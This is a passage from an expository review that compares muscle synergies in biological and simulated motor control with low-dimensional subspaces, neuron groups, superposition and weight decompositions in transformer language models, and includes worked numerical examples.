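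These results are compatible with muscle synergies, because the brain could use synergies for most movements and adjust individual groups of motor units when speed or posture requires it. But the results weaken the argument that the nervous system must use a few controls because it could not manage more. The human pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord has about a million nerve fibres, and Marshall and colleagues see little reason to doubt that it could carry detailed commands. However, their evidence comes from one monkey pushing against a sensor, and the number of signals in the cortex is an upper limit on what it could send to the muscles. It is still unknown how many of those signals reach the muscles during ordinary movement.

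## Simulated bodies and the gap between a good fit and good control

In simulations, a neural network can control a body muscle by muscle. Researchers can build synergies into the network by restricting it to a few fixed muscle patterns, or leave it unrestricted. They can also record every muscle signal, remove part of the signals and run the same movement again, which nobody can do with a living person. Synergies make control much easier to learn. However, a few components that reproduce a controller's muscle signals almost perfectly can still fail to control the body.

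### Walking with twenty synergies

These networks learn by reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the network (the "policy") receives the state of the body, such as the length and speed of each muscle, and outputs a command for every muscle. A reward measures how well the body performs the task, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase this reward. Early in training, the policy can find useful commands only by varying its output at random.

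This works badly with many muscles. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the usual exploration method, which perturbs each muscle independently at every time step. Independent changes mostly cancel out. If 25 muscles pull a joint the same way and each command changes at random by +0.1 or −0.1, the total typically changes by about 0.5 (0.1 times the square root of 25). If all 25 change together, the total changes by 2.5. A learner that varies muscles in groups therefore tries larger movements.

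Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023) gave a learner such groups in *SAR* ("synergistic action representation"), using a simulated hand with 39 muscles and a simulated pair of legs with 80. An ordinary policy first practised an easy task in a "play phase". The researchers recorded its muscle activations and extracted 20 synergies, which captured over 80% of the variance in either body. A new policy then learned to use these synergies.

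For the legs, the new policy outputs 20 numbers, and a fixed matrix converts them into 80 muscle commands. For the hand, the policy also outputs an individual command for each muscle, and the final command is a weighted average of the two:

a = φ × (command from the synergies) + (1 − φ) × (individual command)

The hand policy therefore outputs 59 numbers for 39 muscles, which is more than an ordinary policy needs. The synergies give it good directions to explore without ruling any out.

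After 3 million training steps, including the play phase, the legs walked 11.7 metres with synergies, compared with 0.8 metres for an ordinary policy given the same amount of training. On uneven ground that neither policy had been trained on, the distances were 2.3 and 0.8 metres. Berg and colleagues then used the same 20 synergies to train new policies on hills, stairs, uneven ground and diagonal walking. These averaged about 8 metres, compared with 0.5 metres for ordinary policies. With synergies, the hand learned to turn 100 different objects to a given orientation and succeeded over 70% of the time. Two alternative methods succeeded less than 20% of the time, although one of them had also been trained on the same easy task beforehand.

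The walking result supports the control claim, since 20 signals were enough to make an 80-muscle body walk. The leg synergies presumably capture which muscles work well together in this body. They can't be a compressed walking skill, because the play policy that supplied them had not learned to walk. Variance was also a fair guide to usefulness in the hand, where the eight synergies that explained the most variance (60%) contributed most to the final policy. The method also sped up learning for a robot hand and a humanoid with motors at the joints, so the benefit isn't specific to muscles.

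### Grouping muscles by mechanics

*DynSyn* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gets its muscle groups from the body itself, with no play phase. It sets the joints moving at random speeds, records the length of every muscle over 500,000 frames, and groups the muscles whose lengths change together. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas had shown with cadaver fingers that joints alone produce such patterns. This was a problem for anyone looking for synergies in the nervous system, but it helps DynSyn because muscles that lengthen together tend to have similar effects, so they can share a command.

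The policy sends one command to each muscle group and adds corrections for individual muscles based on the state of the body. The limit on these corrections loosens during training. One muscle in each group needs no correction, so a body with 700 muscles in 100 groups requires 100 group commands and 600 corrections. The groups guide learning, but the policy still has 700 outputs, as many as an ordinary policy.

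| Study and body | Muscles | Synergies or groups | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, legs | 80 | 20 | Walk forwards | 11.7 m, against 0.8 m |
| Berg and colleagues, hand | 39 | 20, plus individual commands | Turn 100 objects | Over 70% success, against under 20% |
| He and colleagues, legs | 100 | 40, plus corrections | Walk forwards | Higher reward in fewer steps than three baselines |
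| He and colleagues, full body | 700 | 100, plus corrections | Imitate a recorded walk | The only one of four methods to do well |

The three baselines were a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, SAR, and a method with improved exploration. DynSyn learned faster than all three on six tasks, which also included an arm moving a bottle and an ostrich running on 120 muscles. He and colleagues report these gains as learning curves averaged over five runs.

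He and colleagues also tried 40 random groups on the 100-muscle legs. These did worse and were less consistent than the mechanical groups, but still beat the standard algorithm without groups. Part of DynSyn's advantage must therefore come from something other than finding the right groups. They suggest it comes from the state-dependent corrections. Whatever the explanation, faster learning is poor evidence that a body really consists of the groups its designers chose.

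Grouping also fails on harder tasks. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in simulated sport and reports tests of standard learners on its tasks. In table tennis, with 273 muscles, learners returned no balls with grouping alone and 2% when grouping was combined with gradually harder practice. In a penalty kick with 290 muscles, none of the standard learners could even stand, with or without grouping. These learners had only 10 million training steps and default settings, so longer training or better settings might improve the results.

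The winning table tennis team, which scored 100% in the opening round and 64% in the harder final, reduced the number of controls in another way. Its policy chose target positions for the joints, and a separate program worked out the muscle activations needed to reach them. This conversion can change with the body's posture, unlike a fixed synergy matrix. *Lambda-Hold Control* contrasts fixed synergies with those of people, which vary with task and state.

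Controlling a very large body also does not require grouping its muscles. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a system that learned to control 700 muscles directly. Across 50 trained policies, a single component explained about half of the variance in joint angles, while the variance in muscle activity was spread over many components. Simple movements can therefore come from complicated muscle activity. The analysis probably exaggerates this contrast, because it pooled policies that used different muscle activity to produce similar movements.

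### Low rank inside a controller

Some evidence for synergies comes from a controller's internal activity. *MetaMorph* (2022), by Gupta and colleagues, trained a single transformer to control many differently shaped robots, with one token per limb. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each limb's vector with a weighted average of information from all the limbs. The weights form a matrix with one row per limb, and each row adds up to 1. Gupta and colleagues measured the matrix's stable rank:

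stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

The σ values, called singular values, measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and σ₁ is the largest. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has rank three, but its stable rank is only 102/100, or 1.02, because one direction dominates. In MetaMorph, the stable rank was low and rose and fell as the robot moved, with groups of limbs receiving attention together. Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign of motor synergies.

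This is weak evidence, because attention determines how information travels between limbs inside the network, while synergies are about which commands the network sends out together. Suppose a robot has four limbs and each attends equally to all four. Every row of the attention matrix is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so its stable rank is 1. But each limb also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, which includes its sensor readings, and later steps can turn these vectors into four unrelated commands. If each limb attends only to itself, the stable rank is 4, but the limbs might still move in unison if they receive the same readings. A test for synergies would have to restrict the commands and check whether the robot still moved properly.

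### Deleting components from a working controller

Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025) ran this test on muscle commands in *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control*. Their controller, KINESIS, moves the same 80-muscle legs that SAR used but has no built-in synergies. It learned from 1.9 hours of recorded human movement, including walking, turning and running. Further training taught it to walk to a chosen spot.

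The researchers recorded its muscle activity during this last task and applied principal components analysis. As in human recordings, relatively few components explained most of the variance. They then repeated the task, but reduced each command to its first few components before it reached the muscles. Performance returned to normal only when the commands kept almost all of their dimensions, so the components that explained most of the variance were not enough for the legs to walk to the target normally.

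Wang and colleagues analyzed a controller that takes penalty kicks with the 290-muscle body. The controller is probably a descendant of KINESIS, which formed the basis of a winning entry. Fifty components explained 95.03% of the variance in its muscle signals, but it needed at least 120 to reach 95% of its normal performance. It therefore did not need a separate signal for every muscle, but relying on variance explained would have underestimated the number of components it needed by more than half.

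The SAR legs walked on 20 synergies, but KINESIS needed almost all 80 dimensions to control the same muscles, probably mainly because SAR's policy learned with the restriction in place. It could find a way of walking that 20 synergies allowed and learn to correct its errors with them. KINESIS learned with every muscle available and then lost some of its signals without a chance to adapt. The tasks also differed, since KINESIS had to reach targets in various directions. Deleting components shows how many dimensions an existing controller relies on, which can be far more than a new controller would need for the same task.

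*Arnold* extends this result to a single controller that works with several bodies and performs 14 tasks, from moving one finger to walking. Removing components from its commands by the same method showed that variance explained again underestimated the number of dimensions needed for control. Although the controller's synergies did not carry over between tasks, practice on some tasks helped a network learn new ones faster. *Arnold* suggests that what the tasks have in common may lie in earlier stages of the network, before it computes muscle commands.

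These results don't prove that human controllers have as many dimensions as KINESIS, although its muscle activity somewhat resembles ours. Simos and colleagues compared this activity with recordings from nine people walking. KINESIS matched the recordings significantly better than DynSyn did, but less well than the people matched one another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synergies, because KINESIS had also learned from human movement data. But copying human posture can't fully explain the better match, since KINESIS's joint angles were only slightly closer to people's than DynSyn's were.

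### How a 99% fit can fail

An example with two opposing muscles shows how this happens. Suppose one bends the elbow with activation m₁ and the other straightens it with activation m₂, so the net pull is m₁ − m₂. Tensing both equally stiffens the arm without moving it. The task requires a net pull that alternates between 2 and −2, while the overall tension varies between 40 and 60 for reasons irrelevant to the task.

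| Moment | Activations (m₁, m₂) | Net pull | Activations rebuilt from one component | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (41, 39) | 2 | (40, 40) | 0 |
| 2 | (39, 41) | −2 | (40, 40) | 0 |
| 3 | (61, 59) | 2 | (60, 60) | 0 |
| 4 | (59, 61) | −2 | (60, 60) | 0 |

The average activation is (50, 50), and the direction of greatest variance is (1, 1). The squared distance from the average is 202 at each of the four moments, or 808 in total. Rebuilding the activations from the first component alone gives an error of 1 for each muscle at each moment, for a total squared error of 8. The component therefore explains 1 − 8/808, or 99%, of the variance, but the rebuilt activations never move the arm.

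The damage an error does to the task depends on its direction. At moment 1, the reconstruction changes the activations by (−1, 1), which eliminates the net pull. A change of (1, 1) is equally large, but it gives (42, 40) and leaves the net pull at 2. If H again stands for the effect of each muscle, here (1, −1), then an error e in the activations produces an error He in the task. Principal components analysis minimises the size of e without accounting for H. A small error can therefore ruin the task if it lies in a direction that affects it, whereas errors in the null space of H have no effect on the task, however large they are.

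De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll measured such errors in *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?* (2013). People used the wrist to aim a force in two dimensions, and the researchers rebuilt their muscle activity from synergies and calculated the force that the rebuilt activity would have produced. The synergies introduced substantial aiming errors. In further simulations, sets of muscles with more redundancy gave a better fit to the muscle activity but worse aim. We would expect this from the elbow example, because extra muscles enlarge the null space and give the analysis more harmless variation to fit. Tasks with more dimensions also required more synergies.

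Cubillos and colleagues found a related gap in brain-machine interfaces, which decode intended movements from brain activity. Synergies compressed the data from finger movements but did not improve the decoding. Compression can help a decoder if it mostly removes noise, but it can also remove information that the decoder needs to distinguish one finger's movement from another's. A decoder that did equally well with fewer signals would still be simpler, but this is a weaker benefit than better control.

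### Why the variance collects where it matters least

In the elbow example, the largest variation happened to be irrelevant to the task. Latash found the same pattern in real movements, and *The uncontrolled manifold concept* (Scholz and Schöner, 1999) describes a way to detect it. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all postures that give a chosen task variable the same value, so it is the curved counterpart of a null space.

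Their method starts with a guess about what the nervous system controls. A researcher splits the variation between repeated movements into the parts that Latash calls "good" (harmless to the task) and "bad", then divides the variance of each part by its number of dimensions. For the pointing arm, with four good dimensions and three bad ones, variances of 8 and 3 would become 2 and 1 per dimension, which would suggest that the nervous system keeps the fingertip steadier than the joints. When Scholz and Schöner applied the method to people rising from a chair, they found that the position of the body's centre of mass was tightly controlled, while the height of the head was no steadier than the joint movements would suggest. The method can therefore show which directions are important for control when nobody knows this in advance.

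In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan explained why a good controller would produce this pattern. In their theory, the nervous system continually chooses the commands that minimise the expected task error plus a penalty for effort, given the current state of the body. Effort is penalised partly because stronger muscle commands are noisier. This leads to the minimal intervention principle, under which the controller corrects only deviations that would interfere with the task.

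The two-finger task makes this precise. Suppose the total force is too high by E, and the controller can change the two forces by u₁ and u₂. It minimises

(E + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where r sets the cost of effort and noise. Setting the derivatives with respect to u₁ and u₂ to zero gives

u₁ = u₂ = −E / (2 + r)

If the fingers press with 7 and 5 newtons, the target is 10 and r is 0.5, then E is 2 and each force falls by 0.8. The new forces are 6.2 and 4.2, which total 10.4. One finger still presses 2 newtons harder, because correcting the difference would take effort without improving the total. Returning both fingers to 5 newtons would give exactly 10, but the overall cost would be 2 instead of 0.8.

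Noise can therefore build up in the difference between the fingers, while the controller keeps removing it from the total. This would produce the pattern Latash found, in which most of the variance is in the harmless direction and the controller's own activity is in the smaller component.

Large components can matter for control too, because a leg can't take a step without large changes in muscle activity, and those changes contribute to the variance. In KINESIS, the largest components presumably produce the basic rhythm of walking, while many of the small ones correct balance and direction. If so, deleting the small components would leave the muscle signals looking almost normal but make the body stumble or miss its target.

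The same equation also shows how synergies can appear without built-in modules. The corrections u₁ and u₂ are always equal, so a single pattern, (1, 1), explains all of their variance. But the controller chooses each correction separately, and they are equal only because the task depends on the sum. If the task were to keep the difference x₁ − x₂ constant, the corrections would be equal and opposite, and the apparent synergy would be (1, −1). KINESIS is close to such a controller, because it responds to the state of the body and its training rewarded accurate movement and penalised effort. Its muscle signals also had a few dominant components, although its designers had built in no synergies.

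Optimal feedback control and the theory of built-in synergies make different predictions when the effects of the muscles change. A controller that can choose any muscle pattern should be able to use a new one as soon as it has learned what each muscle now does. After the incompatible virtual surgeries, people were slow to find patterns that their estimated synergies could not produce, which optimal feedback control doesn't explain by itself. The two theories are compatible, however, since a nervous system could choose the best command that its synergies allow.

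## Low-dimensional subspaces in the activations of transformers

Researchers can apply synergy analysis to transformers with few changes. They record a network's activations on many inputs, rather than muscle activity at many moments, and look for a few directions that account for those activations. As with simulated bodies, they can delete any direction from the activations and run the same input again. A narrow task may need only one direction, while fully describing what a single layer represents can take thousands.

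### Directions that are both active and relevant

In the elbow example, principal components analysis discarded the direction that moved the arm, because it ignored what each muscle does. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for directions along which the activations vary and to which the output is sensitive. Schiffman calls the subspace they span an algorithmic core.

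The method starts at one layer. The rows of a matrix X are the activation vectors for many inputs, minus their average. The rows of a second matrix, J, are derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations. The singular value decomposition of XJᵀ gives patterns across the inputs, ranked jointly by activity and effect on the output scores. Multiplying Xᵀ by the first few patterns gives the directions in activation space that span the core.

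For the elbow, the rows of X are (−9, −11), (−11, −9), (11, 9) and (9, 11), and every row of J is (1, −1). Every column of XJᵀ is therefore the same pattern, (2, −2, 2, −2). Multiplying the rows of X by these four numbers and adding the results gives (8, −8), so the core is the direction (1, −1), which held 1% of the variance but all of the control.

Schiffman then tests the core by changing the activations. At the first moment in the elbow example, with changes measured from the average of (50, 50), the tests look like this:

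| Test | Activations | Net pull |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (41, 39) | 2 |
| Keep only the core | (51, 49) | 2 |
| Remove the core | (40, 40) | 0 |
| Flip the core | (39, 41) | −2 |

A core is sufficient if the network still performs the task with only the core, and necessary if performance drops to about chance without it. Flipping tests whether the core can also reverse the behaviour.

### Cores in small networks

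Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each of the four symbols had a 75% chance of repeating and was otherwise followed by the next symbol in a fixed cycle. The highest possible prediction accuracy is therefore 75%, and random guessing gives 25%.

Each network had a core of three dimensions out of 64. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core and fell to between 24% and 26% without it. Three dimensions make sense here because the probabilities of four symbols add up to 100%, so only three of them can vary independently.

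The three cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, as random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space usually are, but the states moved within them in nearly the same way. For each core, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one. Schiffman then compared the matrices' eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix shrinks and rotates vectors and don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The true process has the eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5 (besides a trivial 1). All three networks reproduced the complex pair to two decimals and came within 0.02 of 0.5.

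Principal components analysis found the same core in this task, but variance explained was a poor measure of its size. It took 43 to 46 components to reach 99.9% of the variance, but only three or four directions to reach 99.9% of Schiffman's combined measure. A 99.9% variance threshold would therefore have overestimated the number of dimensions needed, whereas variance explained underestimated it with KINESIS.

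The second task was addition modulo 53, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 50 + 5 = 2. Three two-layer transformers quickly memorised the sums they trained on, but their accuracy on new sums stayed near chance until about the 800th pass through the data, then jumped. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Small cores that passed both tests appeared at the same time.

Inside the cores, adding 1 was a rotation. A network can place the 53 numbers around a circle and add by rotating it. This solution has 26 versions with different step sizes, each of which takes up two dimensions. One version would be enough, but every network used several, and these differed across the three networks.

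Because of this redundancy, the two tests give different dimension counts. After 2,000 passes, about 10 of the 128 dimensions were enough for the task, but Schiffman had to remove about 18 to reduce accuracy to near chance, because the rotations that remained when fewer were removed could still perform the task. When training was extended to 20,000 passes, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions that had to be removed kept rising, although the number sufficient for the task was stable.

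Schiffman traces the growth to weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. As with effort in the two-finger task, splitting a total lowers the sum of squares. Producing a total of 10 with one rotation gives a penalty of 10², or 100, while splitting it equally between two gives 5² + 5², or 50. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Training can therefore add redundancy that makes a behaviour harder to remove but no harder to produce.

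### Cores in language models

For larger models, Schiffman chose subject-verb agreement as the task. For example, "The key to the cabinets" should continue with "is", although the nearest noun is plural. The score was the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", and performance was the probability that a plural prompt scores higher than a singular one. A performance of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that singular prompts always score higher. The six models were GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, with 124 million to 32 billion weights.

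In each model, a single direction in a late layer was enough. Performance was 0.81 to 0.93 normally, at least 0.92 with only the core, 0.10 to 0.24 without it, and below 0.10 with the core flipped. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", flipping lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Schiffman also flipped the direction while the models generated text freely, at points where one of the four verbs was likely. GPT-2 Medium then wrote that all men "is created equal", and errors also appeared in verbs that weren't used to define the score.

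Without the core, the models did worse than guessing, so the other dimensions still contained information about grammatical number. The prompts paired each subject with a second noun of the opposite number, and the models were presumably matching that noun instead. This would also explain why they did better than normal with only the core.

A one-dimensional result was likely because Schiffman defined the task by a single score. In GPT-2 Large, the core sits just before the unembedding, where the score is a linear function of the activations, so the method could return only one direction. In the other five models, different prompts could have contributed different directions, but the second direction was at most a fortieth as strong as the first. Subtracting the average activations for singular prompts from those for plural ones, a simpler method, gave almost the same direction.

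Different models' positions along this direction were also correlated on the same prompts, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable between models that distinguish singular from plural, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the two nouns' number.

Indirect object identification requires several steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to notice that John appears twice and answer "Mary". A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word could reverse the answer, but removing it left performance at 0.80 or higher. Schiffman therefore added a second core at the repeated name. Removing both brought performance close to guessing on the prompts used to choose their size, but left it at up to 0.69 on new sentences with new names. The same number of principal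 components preserved the task nearly as well on their own, but removing them did much less damage in most models, so it is evidently easier to find a subspace that is sufficient for the task than one that is necessary.

| Task | Dimensions available | Sufficient | Necessary | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 64 | 3 | 3 | Eigenvalues of the true process |
| Addition modulo 53, after 2,000 passes | 128 | About 10 | About 18 | Rotation, with different step sizes |
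| Subject-verb agreement | 768 to 5,120 | 1 | 1 | Position along a singular-plural axis |
| Indirect object | 768 to 5,120 at each of two sites | 6 to 51 in total | 16 to 143 in total | Linear map from the first core to the second |

All four tasks are very narrow. The hardest is a choice between two names, and even for that task a core can have more than a hundred dimensions. The method also needs someone to choose a task, write prompts for it and define a score, so it can't discover what a model does in general. The results support the control claim for these tasks. They are weaker evidence for modules, because the ablations measured only the effect on the task itself and not on other behaviour.

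### Synergies among hidden units

Another approach factorises activations without choosing a task, using nearly the same mathematics as muscle synergies. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each of the MLP's hidden units, or neurons, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The MLP's output is therefore a matrix times a list of activations, just as the force on the cursor was f = Hm in the virtual surgeries.

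Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collected these activations in a matrix A, with one row per unit and one column per token, and factorised it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a fixed pattern across the units, like a muscle synergy, and Y gives how strongly each pattern is recruited for each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, but those of Z can, because hidden units can have negative activations. The method is therefore called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation. Shafran and colleagues also set all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, which limits each pattern to a small group of units.

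They extracted between 100 and 400 patterns per layer. Researchers choose this number, as they do with muscles, and their other choices also shape the result. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) treats principal components analysis, a standard clustering method and non-negative factorisation as the same factorisation under different constraints.

Shafran and colleagues mainly tested whether the patterns could steer a model's output. GPT-4o-mini first described the concept each pattern seemed to represent. The researchers then amplified the pattern while Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The patterns steered better than features from sparse autoencoders, a more common method, in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions calculated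 from examples of the concept. Only the best of 14 combinations of strength and sign counted for each pattern, so the ratings don't measure how reliably a pattern steers without careful tuning.

The patterns for the days of the week come closer to a test of modules. They shared some units, and each day also had units of its own. Amplifying the shared units in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Saturday's own units raised the score of "Saturday" by 2.4 and "Sunday" by 0.7, and slightly lowered the other five. Amplifying Tuesday's own units mostly suppressed the other days, lowering their scores by 2.2 to 3.3 while raising "Tuesday" by 0.5. Modules should have selective effects like these, but the experiment compared only the names of days.

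### Superposition

Shafran and colleagues never extracted as many as 500 patterns from a layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons at larger scale remain limited. A sparse autoencoder starts from the opposite assumption, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It is a small network that converts an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths c, and then rebuilds x from it:

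c = ReLU(Ex + b), x ≈ Dc

E, b and D are trained to give an accurate reconstruction with as few active features as possible, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a dictionary with twice as many features as hidden units, which would be 6,144 features for a layer of 3,072 units. Fewer than half of them might be active enough to interpret, and many never activated. Even so, the list is far longer than the handful of synergies in a typical muscle study.

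The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, provided that only a few are active at once. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are present but at half their strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel out and all three outputs are 0.

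If the three features are equally common and occur one at a time, principal components analysis does not help, because the activations vary equally in every direction. No smaller set of components can summarize them, and no component corresponds to a feature. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* that single neurons in transformers often respond to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would also explain this, which has long made it difficult to interpret networks one neuron at a time.

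Small cores are therefore compatible with dictionaries of thousands of features. A language model has to handle verb agreement, weekdays, chemistry and much else, but only a few of these matter for any one word. Tests of a single task therefore find only a few dimensions, even though describing all text requires many features. Muscle studies are usually closer to single-task tests, because they record only one task or a handful. *Arnold*'s synergies did not carry over between tasks, which suggests that describing the body's movements across many tasks might also require more synergies.

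### Looking for modules in OPT

A few researchers have looked for large modules directly. In *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), Pochinkov examined two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights. The ideal result would have been a component for writing code that would continue even a passage of Shakespeare with code after the rest of the model was removed.

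One approach treats a network as a graph. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a study of small image networks, calls a network modular if its neurons fall into sets with strong connections within each set and weak connections between sets. Pochinkov found no good way to represent attention as such a graph, because the graph's size would depend on the number of tokens. Another idea was to look for a bottleneck where modules pass short summaries to each other. The network as a whole has no bottleneck, because the residual stream carries the input past every layer, and the attention blocks showed no clear bottleneck either.

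Pochinkov then compared activations for ten texts: four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, the activations for the papers were similar to each other, as were those for the code, but those for the news articles had little in common. Pochinkov reports no strong evidence for or against modules. Ten texts is a very small sample, and similar activations might only reflect shared vocabulary. The experiment also removed nothing from the model, so it could not show whether the model used separate parts.

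Later studies that intervened on models had mixed results. In a follow-up, *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov pruned models to remove their coding ability while keeping their other abilities, and vice versa, and reported a separation of up to roughly 65–75%. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) found that disturbing groups of neurons associated with a function significantly affected that function. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the clusters in ordinary trained models are highly entangled, and added a term to the training objective to make them more separate. These results suggest that abilities in ordinary models are partly separable, but not cleanly enough to isolate one.

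### Synergy in information theory

In information theory, "synergy" means almost the opposite of what it means in "muscle synergy". It refers to information that is available only from several sources jointly. If two people each toss a coin, for example, you can't tell from either coin alone whether the two match, but you can from both together. Information is redundant if each source provides it alone. The muscles in a muscle synergy would count as redundant, because their activity rises and falls together, so any one of them shows how strongly the nervous system is recruiting the pattern.

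In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of synergy between attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token while models wrote 100-token responses. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information that persisted over time was synergistic and how much was redundant. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Published training snapshots of Pythia-1B show that this pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

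They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they chose the redundant ones. This complicates modular control, because the heads that matter most for these problems seem to be the ones whose contributions are hardest to separate.

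The measurement is crude, however, because the length of a head's output leaves out its direction, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also points out that the result covers only pairs of heads, because a full decomposition over all of them is intractable. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, where noise might do more damage for reasons unrelated to synergy. Adding noise to the less synergistic heads of the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of location.

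## Splitting a language model's weights into parts

If researchers could split a model's weights into modules, they could change a behaviour permanently by changing one module. The most detailed attempt so far divided a small language model into about 10,000 parts, of which the model needs roughly 200 for any one token. Changing one of these parts by hand had the intended effect. But the total number of parts is still in the thousands, and removing parts that the model supposedly doesn't need can ruin its output.

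### Weights as sums of rank-one parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire, describe their method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part is a column u times a row v. For an input vector x, the part multiplies u by the number v · x and adds the result to the matrix's output. So v determines which inputs the part responds to, and u is the pattern it adds. Like a muscle synergy, each part has a fixed pattern (u) and a variable strength (v · x).

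For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is the sum of two parts. One has the row (1, 0) and the column (1, 1), and the other has the row (0, 1) and the column (1, −1). For the input (3, 0), the first part adds 3 times (1, 1), which gives (3, 3). The second part's strength is 0, so removing it doesn't change the output for this input.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Singular value decomposition gives one of them, but it ignores what later layers do with the output. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts with four properties:

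- They are faithful to the weights, meaning that they add up to the original matrices. A leftover matrix absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
- They are minimal, so each input needs as few of them as possible.
- They are mechanistically faithful. On any input, the output should stay nearly the same after the removal of any combination of unneeded parts, whether wholly or partly.
- They are simple, so each part does as little as possible.

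A separate neural network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. This importance network is a transformer that receives the model's activations from every layer. Going by its listed dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together. It penalises high importance estimates, which favours using few parts, and checks the estimates by weakening parts and running the model again. Each part's strength is multiplied by

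m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is its estimated importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully in place, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 (removed) to 1 (untouched). If the model's output changes, training has to improve the parts or raise the estimates.

Bushnaq and colleagues choose r either at random or adversarially, with an optimiser that searches for the values that change the output most. Random choices rarely hit the most damaging combinations among thousands of parts. Training without the adversary produced decompositions for which such a search could find values of r that made predictions worse than random guessing.

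The adversary is the main advance over two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition split a network into parts that each spanned all its weights, so each part took as much memory to store as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the rank-one parts, which take less memory, and the random removals. Both studies focused mainly on toy models.

Another addition is a penalty that encourages simplicity, because even a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated jobs. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens for which a part is needed. One part needed for four tokens adds 4 × log₂(1 + 4), or about 9.3, to the penalty, while two parts needed for two tokens each add a total of 2 × 2 × log₂(1 + 2), or about 6.3. Splitting the part therefore lowers the penalty if its two jobs come up at different times.

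### Why every combination has to be removable

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles its input. A bad decomposition could split this weight into three parts, A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2, which add up to 2 as required. Suppose the importance network rates only A as necessary for small inputs and only B for large ones. For a small input of 3, the output depends on which of the other parts remain:

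| Parts left in place | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 6 |
| A and B | 4 | 12 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

B and C cancel each other, so removing both has no effect. This decomposition would therefore pass a test that removed all the unneeded parts together, even though the network treats small and large inputs the same way. Removing B or C alone changes the output, so both count as necessary under the stricter test. The decomposition then needs three parts for every input, which makes it worse than a single part equal to 2.

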